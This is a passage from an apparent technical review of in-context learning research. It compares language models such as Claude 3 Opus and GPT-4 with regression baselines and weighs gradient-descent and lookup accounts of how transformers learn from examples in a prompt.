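| Always predicting zero | about 40 |

Without rounding, linear regression would have no error here. Rounding moves a feature by 0.0025 on average, and the average weight is 50, which gives an expected error of 0.125. Claude 3 Opus is therefore close to the lowest error possible with the rounded text. Its predictions also differ from those of linear regression by at most 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 on average, less than 1% of a typical output.

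This agreement doesn't distinguish least squares from other methods that recover the weights, because the main tests used 50 examples and at most ten features, which is enough data for any of them to work.

Vacareanu and colleagues also ranked more than 50 methods on several kinds of task. The next table gives average ranks, where 1 is best. The Friedman functions are three standard nonlinear test problems, and the last column covers functions computed by randomly initialised neural networks.

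| Method | Linear, 1 to 3 features | Friedman | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Linear regression with quadratic terms | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Neighbour rule, best of three versions | 28.7 | 25.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 40.5 |
| Average of all outputs | 48.5 | 43.0 | 33.5 |

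On linear tasks, Claude 3 Opus did worse when more features mattered. With three relevant features out of ten, random forests and gradient boosting both outperformed it, although 50 noiseless examples are plenty for least squares. GPT-4's average rank on linear tasks is slightly better than ridge regression's (15.3), but this means little because ridge's default penalty of 1 shrinks the weights by about 2%, which adds error without any benefit when the outputs have no noise.

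The random networks are the clearest exception to the language models' good results. On these, the nearest-neighbour rule does better than every language model, and Llama 2 70B does worse than predicting the average output. By contrast, Garg and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on millions of random two-layer networks, came close to the lowest possible error on them. A model's success on a function class therefore seems to depend heavily on its training data.

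### Neighbours along the right feature

To check whether the language models were using a better neighbour rule, Vacareanu and colleagues compared them with 70 versions, which combined seven neighbour counts, five distance measures and two ways of weighting the neighbours. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet outperformed all 70 on every task in this comparison. (The comparison presumably left out the random networks, where ordinary neighbour rules had already beaten Claude 3 Opus.)

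All 70 versions measure distance over all features in the same fixed way. In the task with one relevant feature out of three, a rule that compared only the relevant feature would do much better. By a rough calculation, copying the output of the nearest example along that feature gives an expected error of about 2.7. GPT-4's error of 2.26 is similar, so it is compatible with a lookup that first identifies the relevant feature.

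Claude 3 Opus's result is harder to explain as a weighted average of the example outputs, because such an average cannot fall outside their range. The same limit counted against neighbour averaging in Garg and colleagues' transformers. The true answer lies outside that range in about 2 out of 51 prompts. Even if a weighted average were perfect on all the other prompts, its errors on these would give an expected error of about 0.8, well above Claude 3 Opus's 0.14.

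### Contamination, rounding and explanations

The weights and inputs were random, so the models can hardly have memorised the prompts. Their training text could still have made them familiar with the kind of function, especially the Friedman problems, which date from 1991. Vacareanu and colleagues made several checks:

- They invented five new nonlinear functions. On one of these, a rising line with oscillations, eight of the ten best methods were language models.
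- They told the models which Friedman problem the data came from, and the errors hardly changed.
- They tested Falcon 40B, a model with public training data. It outperformed gradient boosting and random forests on linear tasks with one feature, though it was weaker than newer models.

They also used public datasets that had been available for years. On a liver disorders dataset, Claude 3 Opus had an error of 3.04, compared with 2.79 for predicting the average output. A model that had memorised the data would have done much better. Rounding doesn't explain the results either, since GPT-4 still outranked many baselines on two Friedman problems when the numbers had five decimal places.

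When Vacareanu and colleagues left out the instruction to give only a number, Claude 3 Opus sometimes produced explanations with its answers, but these were unreliable. On one Friedman problem, it wrote out a linear formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54, but the formula comes to about 3,616. (Vacareanu and colleagues give 4,071 because they drop a minus sign.) On a linear task, its explanation described averaging the two nearest neighbours, but one of these was labelled example 54, and the prompt had only 50 examples.

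Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction. For the line with oscillations, Claude 3 Opus fitted a straight line in its explanation and predicted 40.69. When it gave only a number, it predicted 30.91, and the true answer was 30.86. An explanation that describes linear regression or a neighbour search is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that method when it gives only a number.

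### New Boolean functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on conjunctions, parities and majority functions, which output 1 if most of the relevant bits are 1. They instructed each model to learn the function behind the examples and predict the last label. They wrote the bits as separate characters, as in "Input: 0 0 0 1 0", which avoids most of the problems with number format.

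With 5 or 7 bits and up to 50 examples, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule on conjunctions and majority functions. With 15 bits and up to 100 examples, GPT-4 did slightly better than the rule. On parities, the language models beat chance and were about as accurate as the rule, whereas the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained from scratch never got far above chance.

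The shorter inputs are a weak test because there are only 32 different 5-bit inputs. If all are equally likely, the query repeats one of 45 examples 76% of the time, in which case the model only has to copy the label. With 7 bits this falls to 30%, and with 15 bits it hardly ever happens.

Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must learn from the examples, since there are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of 7 bits. But only $3^7 = 2187$ of these functions are conjunctions, because a conjunction can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it. A model could favour such simple rules because of its training, even if it had never seen the prompt.

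A separate experiment tested for neighbour search inside GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by freezing the pretrained network and training only new input and output layers. On conjunctions, this model did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour rule but much worse than a fully trained transformer. When the labels followed the nearest-neighbour rule, it predicted them almost perfectly, while a frozen network with random weights did little better than chance.

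They also found eight to ten heads that put more than half of their attention on the label of the nearest example. Language training can therefore produce heads that work well for neighbour search. But they found these heads while training the new layers on nearest-neighbour labels, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 searches for neighbours in ordinary text or when it learns conjunctions.

### Classification with more features

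*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested OpenAI's Codex models on linear classification with 16 features. Each prompt contained 16 examples from each class, with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as features. Only the larger models scored above chance. This is evidence that scale helps, but it doesn't show which method those models used, since comparing the query with the average example of each class would also beat chance.

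The more recent *MachineLearningLM* (2025) uses public tables of data to compare two language models, one from the Qwen family and one that received further pretraining, with standard methods, including a nearest-neighbour baseline. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset and examples | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Qwen | Further-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
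| Shuttle, 32 | 85.2 | 90.6 | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Shuttle, 512 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| Splice, 8 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Splice, 512 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| Sylvine, 8 | 50.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 55.7 |
| Sylvine, 512 | 70.7 | 90.7 | 59.9 | 84.0 |

The Qwen model gains little from extra examples. On Sylvine it beats nearest neighbours with 8 examples but loses to them with 512, because only the neighbour rule improves. The further-trained model makes much better use of long prompts on Sylvine, but on Shuttle its accuracy reaches 96.3% with 256 examples and then drops to 82.2% with 512.

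Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested gpt-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 on two classes of Gaussian points, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. They wrote each point as a list of numbers with four decimals and asked only for the label. They used two main signal strengths, with $\|\mu\|$ equal to 0.3 or 6.45, and found that the stronger signal usually helped.

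Neither signal strength is good for telling the methods apart. At the weak signal, with 50 features and 40 examples, the averaging estimator would classify correctly only about 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. At the strong signal, both the averaging estimator and the nearest-neighbour rule would be right almost every time, even with 200 features and five examples. The language models were often only moderately accurate on the strong signal, so they fell short of both methods.

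### The dispute over gradient descent

Dai and colleagues (2022) claimed that language models learn from examples by implicit fine-tuning, as if gradient descent had updated their weights. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) disputes this and describes the original argument as a duality between attention layers and linear layers trained by gradient descent.

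Without the softmax, the duality uses the same algebra as von Oswald and colleagues' construction. A gradient step on a linear layer changes its output for the query by $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, where $e_i$ is proportional to the error on example $i$. This sum has the form of linear attention, and it keeps that form with any values in place of $e_i$. So every linear attention layer can be read as a temporary weight change, but the change is a gradient step only if the values are the errors of some loss, which the duality alone doesn't establish.

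Shen and colleagues argue that evidence from models trained on regression prompts doesn't carry over to language models. They also point out that, at the width of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer needs key and query matrices that are over 99.99% zeros, whereas LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are much less sparse. This second objection is weaker, because rotating the network's internal space can fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

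Their next argument is that a language model's predictions depend on the order of the examples, while the result of a gradient step on a whole batch does not. They measured this on LLaMA-7B with eight examples from AGNews, a news-classification dataset, in ten different orders. The predictions varied more than those of copies fine-tuned by gradient descent, even when the fine-tuning processed examples one at a time.

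Sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, and also with least squares, ridge regression and nearest neighbours, because none of these methods depends on the order of the examples. Garg and colleagues' transformers also read the examples from left to right, so their predictions could depend on the order, yet they come close to least squares. A model can therefore be sensitive to order and still approximately run one of these methods.

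Shen and colleagues then compared predictions directly. They either gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples and tested it without them. Fine-tuning updated either the whole network or only the value matrix of one layer. They then counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens were the same under both methods. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

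In most settings, prompting was also more accurate than fine-tuning on the same number of examples. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 512 raised fine-tuning accuracy from 42% to 69% on AGNews and from 49% to 75% on SST-2, a sentiment dataset.

When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the model that differed in learning rate and length of training, most pairs also had little overlap. Two runs of gradient descent can therefore look like different methods by this measure, so low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning isn't strong evidence that prompting does something other than gradient descent.

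The tasks are also poorly suited to identifying which estimator a model behaves like. A language model has already learned a lot about sentiment and news topics, and the examples may only indicate which task to perform. Vacareanu and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 still performed well when the example labels were random, which no method that fits the labels could do.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. They acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network for a small internal model updated by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues propose something closer to such a model than to fine-tuning the network's own weights. Linear regression prompts would test the equivalence more directly, because the predictions of one gradient step are known exactly. Chandrupatla and colleagues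 describe such a test, comparing TinyLlama-1.1B with one gradient step and with GD++, but report no results from it.

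## Does near-optimal regression count against lookup accounts of language models?

Near-optimal regression refutes the claim that an attention-based network can only average or retrieve what it has seen. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because researchers trained the regression models only on regression prompts.

### Three kinds of lookup

The lookup account can mean any of three claims, each harder to refute than the one before:

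1. The model averages the outputs of similar examples in the prompt.
2. The model retrieves a task that it stored during training.
3. The model smooths over cases in a feature space it has learned, or retrieves a stored procedure and applies it.

Han and colleagues give the clearest statement of prompt averaging. They propose that a language model's answer is "a weighted average over sample labels", with more weight on examples whose meaning is close to the query's. To test this, they averaged the labels in sentiment prompts using the attention weights of single heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With the best heads, this average gave the same answer as the full model up to 89.2% of the time.

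Much of that agreement arises because both methods are usually right. The heads' averages matched the true label up to 86.4% of the time, and GPT-J was 89.6% accurate. Two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of two-way choices.

Raventós and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, task retrieval, in which models "retrieve" relevant pretraining tasks when they read the examples. For regression, the stored-task estimator is the exact form of this proposal.

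The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati gives the broadest lookup account. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) writes that "What LLMs are good at is a form of universal approximate retrieval." Unlike a database, such a model rebuilds its answer word by word and can mix pieces from many sources. Kambhampati mainly discusses planning, and he doubts that training on solved planning problems would change his conclusion, because it would only be "converting the planning task into a memory-based approximate retrieval". On this view, even a reliable learned procedure counts as retrieval.

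*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, limits the claim to "standard" language models. It calls o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering, "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs".

### The argument and what the researchers conclude

The argument from regression against these views has four steps:

1. Trained transformers match least squares on prompts where neighbour averaging fails.
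2. No task stored during training explains the match.
3. So a network built on attention can compute a rule from the examples in its prompt.
4. So lookup is not a general account of what language models do.

Garg and colleagues go as far as the third step. They conclude that transformers can learn complex algorithms that make real use of the examples, but say that how far large language models do so is "still open". Akyürek and colleagues conclude that in-context learners "may rediscover standard estimation algorithms", at least for linear problems. They call their results initial evidence and suggest running the same tests on language models.

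Hill and colleagues disagree with both groups. They conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules are "incapable of explaining the generalization performance of transformers performing ICL" (in-context learning). They think success depends heavily on how the prompt relates to the training data, but they don't propose lookup as the explanation.

### Stored tasks and stored prompts

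The first premise is secure for prompts like those in training, where the transformer's error is far below that of any neighbour average.

The second premise is not fully supported, because for the model trained on only 10,000 weight vectors, Garg and colleagues checked the nearest stored vector but not blends of several. The stored-task estimator is such a blend, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

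A short calculation counts against this model. A blend of this kind can reach no further in the direction of the new task than the furthest stored vector. Among 10,000 standard Gaussian vectors, the furthest reach averages about 3.85, but a new task in 20 dimensions typically has a length of about 4.4. Even with the best possible weights, the blend's expected normalised error is therefore at least about 0.04, by a rough estimate. Garg and colleagues report a much lower error, similar to the standard model's 0.0006.

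Simply finding a similar stored prompt doesn't explain the match either. The inputs of a 40-example prompt contain 800 numbers, so a test prompt almost never resembles a training prompt. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on a fixed set of one million prompts, and its error was again close to the standard model's.

Training on a short list of tasks does not always lead to retrieval. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* describes 12-layer transformers trained on lists of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. The model trained on an ordinary random list approached ridge regression and then turned to retrieval. A second list had the same length, mean and covariance, but its fourth-order statistics, which reflect how often extreme values occur, matched those of a Gaussian. The model trained on this list stayed close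 to ridge regression throughout training, although retrieval would have given a lower training loss. The underlying theory still predicts that such a model would eventually memorise its tasks.

### What the existence claim establishes

The third step requires only that such a network can exist, so one clear case is enough. Akyürek and colleagues proved by construction that suitable weights exist for regression algorithms. Garg and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary training produces a network whose predictions nearly match those of least squares. Hill and colleagues' measurements are evidence against an exact solver, but the third step doesn't require one.

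This result undermines two general arguments for lookup. The first is that every softmax head returns a weighted average, so the whole network must be a kernel smoother. Garg and colleagues' transformer consists of such heads and feed-forward layers, but its predictions are too accurate to be weighted averages of the example outputs.

The other argument starts from how language models are trained. Kambhampati calls them "n-gram models on steroids", because they predict each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, and sees nothing in their training to suggest principled reasoning. Given 40 examples and a query, Garg and colleagues' transformer predicts the output from 81 tokens, which makes it an 82-gram model by this definition. It still fits linear functions that were not in its training data. The term "n-gram model" specifies which tokens a model predicts from, but not how it uses them.

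Kambhampati could reply that this isn't principled reasoning, which for him requires the ability to establish that an answer is correct. The transformer can't do this, and its answers are approximate. The regression results are therefore compatible with his point about guarantees, but they count against the inference that a model without guarantees must be retrieving its answers.

### From regression models to language models

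The fourth step needs evidence that ordinary pretraining produces the same kind of computation. Regression training forces the network to use the examples, but ordinary text may seldom require this. Han and colleagues raise a similar objection to the linear experiments, noting that language models learn from general text with complex meaning and structure, and that their in-context learning emerges without explicit training for it.

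Language models themselves provide simpler counterexamples to prompt averaging, which don't depend on an analogy with small transformers. After "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", no weighted average of "house" and "cat" gives the answer "dog". On numerical prompts, Claude 3 Opus had a lower error than any weighted average of the example outputs could be expected to reach.

These cases don't rule out the other kinds of lookup. A model can translate "chien" only because it learned the word in training, so the translation prompt probably involves retrieval. Claude 3 Opus may have learned how to fit a line from numerical text. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that some language models do more than average the outputs they are shown on some tasks, which is narrower than the fourth step.

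### A single installed procedure

A regression model trained on one narrow class of functions may learn a single procedure and apply it to every prompt. If so, it hasn't learned how to learn in general, and its success is compatible with Kambhampati's view of learned skills as retrieval.

The objection is reasonable, but retrieving a procedure leaves most of the work undone. By a standard result in information theory, describing a $d$-dimensional Gaussian weight vector with normalised error $\epsilon$ takes at least

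$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits on average. For 20 dimensions and an error of 0.0006, this is about 107 bits. Choosing one of 10,000 stored vectors supplies about 13. Choosing the procedure "linear regression" supplies none, because the procedure is the same for every prompt. The model has to extract all the information about $w$ from the examples. Anyone who calls this retrieval has accepted that the model computes a rule from the prompt, which the lookup account denies.

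### Failure outside the training region

Another objection is that the transformer fails on inputs from outside its training subspace. A general regression procedure would work on those inputs, so perhaps the model only interpolates between training cases.

Hill and colleagues suggest that Garg and colleagues' model succeeded on an earlier test because the query differed from the examples within the prompt, while the model's training did not differ from the test in the same way. This could explain the orthant test, but it fits less well with the model's success on inputs from a random subspace. The two groups' results are still compatible, because Garg and colleagues' training had covered every direction.

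The failure shows that the learned procedure works only in a limited region, but so do many calculations that store no cases. The polynomial $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$ approximates the sine function near zero. It gives 0.8417 at $x = 1$, where the correct value is 0.8415, but 34.8 at $x = 6$, where the correct value is $-0.28$. A fitted approximation can fail in the same way, so failure on unfamiliar inputs isn't evidence that the model averages or retrieves.

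### How far "similarity" can stretch

The most difficult objection is that a least-squares prediction is itself a weighted sum of example outputs, with weights $-3$ and $2$ in the two-example prompt. If those weights count as similarities, a perfect match with least squares would confirm the lookup account.

The literature leaves room for this move. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the exponential kernel in attention is one of many possible kernels, each with its own notion of similarity. In Han and colleagues' theorem, the similarity between two inputs is

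$$K(x, x') = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x')$$

where $\phi(x)$ represents the input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of such representations in pretraining. This has nearly the same form as the least-squares weight $x_q^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, except that $\Sigma$ comes from training and not from the prompt.

The formula allows negative similarities. If $\phi(x)$ is the input itself and $\Sigma$ is the identity, the similarities in the two-example prompt are $-1$ and $1$. Kernel regression then divides by their sum, which is zero, so its prediction is undefined. The attention weights in Han and colleagues' experiments are never negative, so the experiments test a more restrictive claim than the theorem.

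A model can even compute a rule by looking up stored prompts. Suppose each prompt has one example $(x, y)$ and a query $q$, all single numbers. A kernel method stores four solved prompts, each with a hidden weight of 1 or $-1$. It measures the similarity between a new prompt and each stored prompt as the cube of their inner product. The new prompt is $(x, y, q) = (1, 3, 2)$, so the hidden weight is 3 and the correct answer is 6.

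| Stored prompt $(x, y, q)$ | Stored answer | Inner product with $(1, 3, 2)$ | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 6 | 216 |
| $(1, 1, -1)$ | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| $(1, -1, 1)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1, 1)$ | −1 | 4 | 64 |

Kernel ridge regression without a penalty multiplies each stored answer by the cube of the inner product between its prompt and the new prompt, adds the results and divides by 24. Here the prediction is $(216 - 8 - 0 - 64)/24 = 6$, although every stored answer is 1 or $-1$. For any new prompt, the same calculation gives exactly $xyq$, which is the averaging estimator's prediction from one example, so the method both looks up stored cases and computes a rule.

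*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* studies this kind of method on a larger scale. With enough training prompts, a kernel method with fixed features learns a term proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x_q$, which lets it handle new tasks. In one test, a related fixed-feature network trained on only four carefully chosen tasks in 3 dimensions predicted new tasks almost perfectly.

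This is still far from least squares on the standard 20-dimensional problem. The learned term is the best-scaled gradient step, which has an expected error of 0.344 with 40 examples. By the paper's estimate, learning it takes about $k^2d^2/2$ training prompts, or 320,000 here. Garg and colleagues' transformer needed only a million prompts to come close to an error of 0.0006. A fixed measure of similarity between whole prompts therefore probably doesn't explain their result, but a learned one might.

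### What a lookup account must rule out

A weighted sum with unrestricted weights can produce any number. To obtain a prediction $\hat y$ from outputs $y_i$ that aren't all zero, it is enough to set

$$\omega_i = \frac{\hat y\, y_i}{\sum_j y_j^2}$$

Weighting the outputs 2 and 1 by 40 and 20 gives a prediction of 100. If similarity weights can take any value, no prediction can count against the lookup account. Limiting the weights makes the account testable.

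| Limit on the weights | Possible predictions from outputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|
| None | any number |
| Non-negative | 0 or more |
| Non-negative, each at most 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Non-negative, sum of 1 | 1 to 2 |

The correct answer to the two-example prompt, $-4$, violates all three real limits. The last limit is the natural one for an account based on averaging, because it holds for neighbour rules, kernel smoothers and single softmax heads. It also holds in any learned feature space. Each head in every softmax transformer satisfies this limit, so it has to apply to the model's final prediction.

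For task retrieval, the corresponding limit is that the implied weight vector must be a blend of stored ones. The results of the 10,000-vector experiment violate this limit. It is much harder to test for language models because nobody has a comparable list of the tasks in their training text.

Classification is a poor test of either limit. If both labels appear in a sentiment prompt, any probability the model assigns to them is some weighted average of the labels shown. Han and colleagues' sentiment experiment could therefore have shown that a particular head's weights were wrong, but not that the model's answer was outside the range a weighted average allows. They acknowledge that their theory can't explain why language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, or why they still perform well when the labels are random.

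Limits on weights don't help test whether a model uses stored procedures, which may involve no averaging. Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning domain, where it solved about 30% of problems. When they changed the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic of the problems intact, GPT-4's performance collapsed. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with such changes. The experiment could have counted against approximate retrieval, because GPT-4 could have done equally well under the new names.

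Some versions of the claim lose this advantage because they also count success after further training as retrieval, so good results on familiar problems can never count against them. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) repeats the view that language models can't reason without access to memorised knowledge. Everything a trained network does, including linear regression, depends on what it learned in training, so this view rules out almost nothing.

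Even the renaming test doesn't distinguish retrieval from a procedure that works only on familiar kinds of input. Hill and colleagues' transformer also failed when the inputs changed but the logic of the problem stayed the same, even though it was fitting a rule to the examples on familiar inputs.
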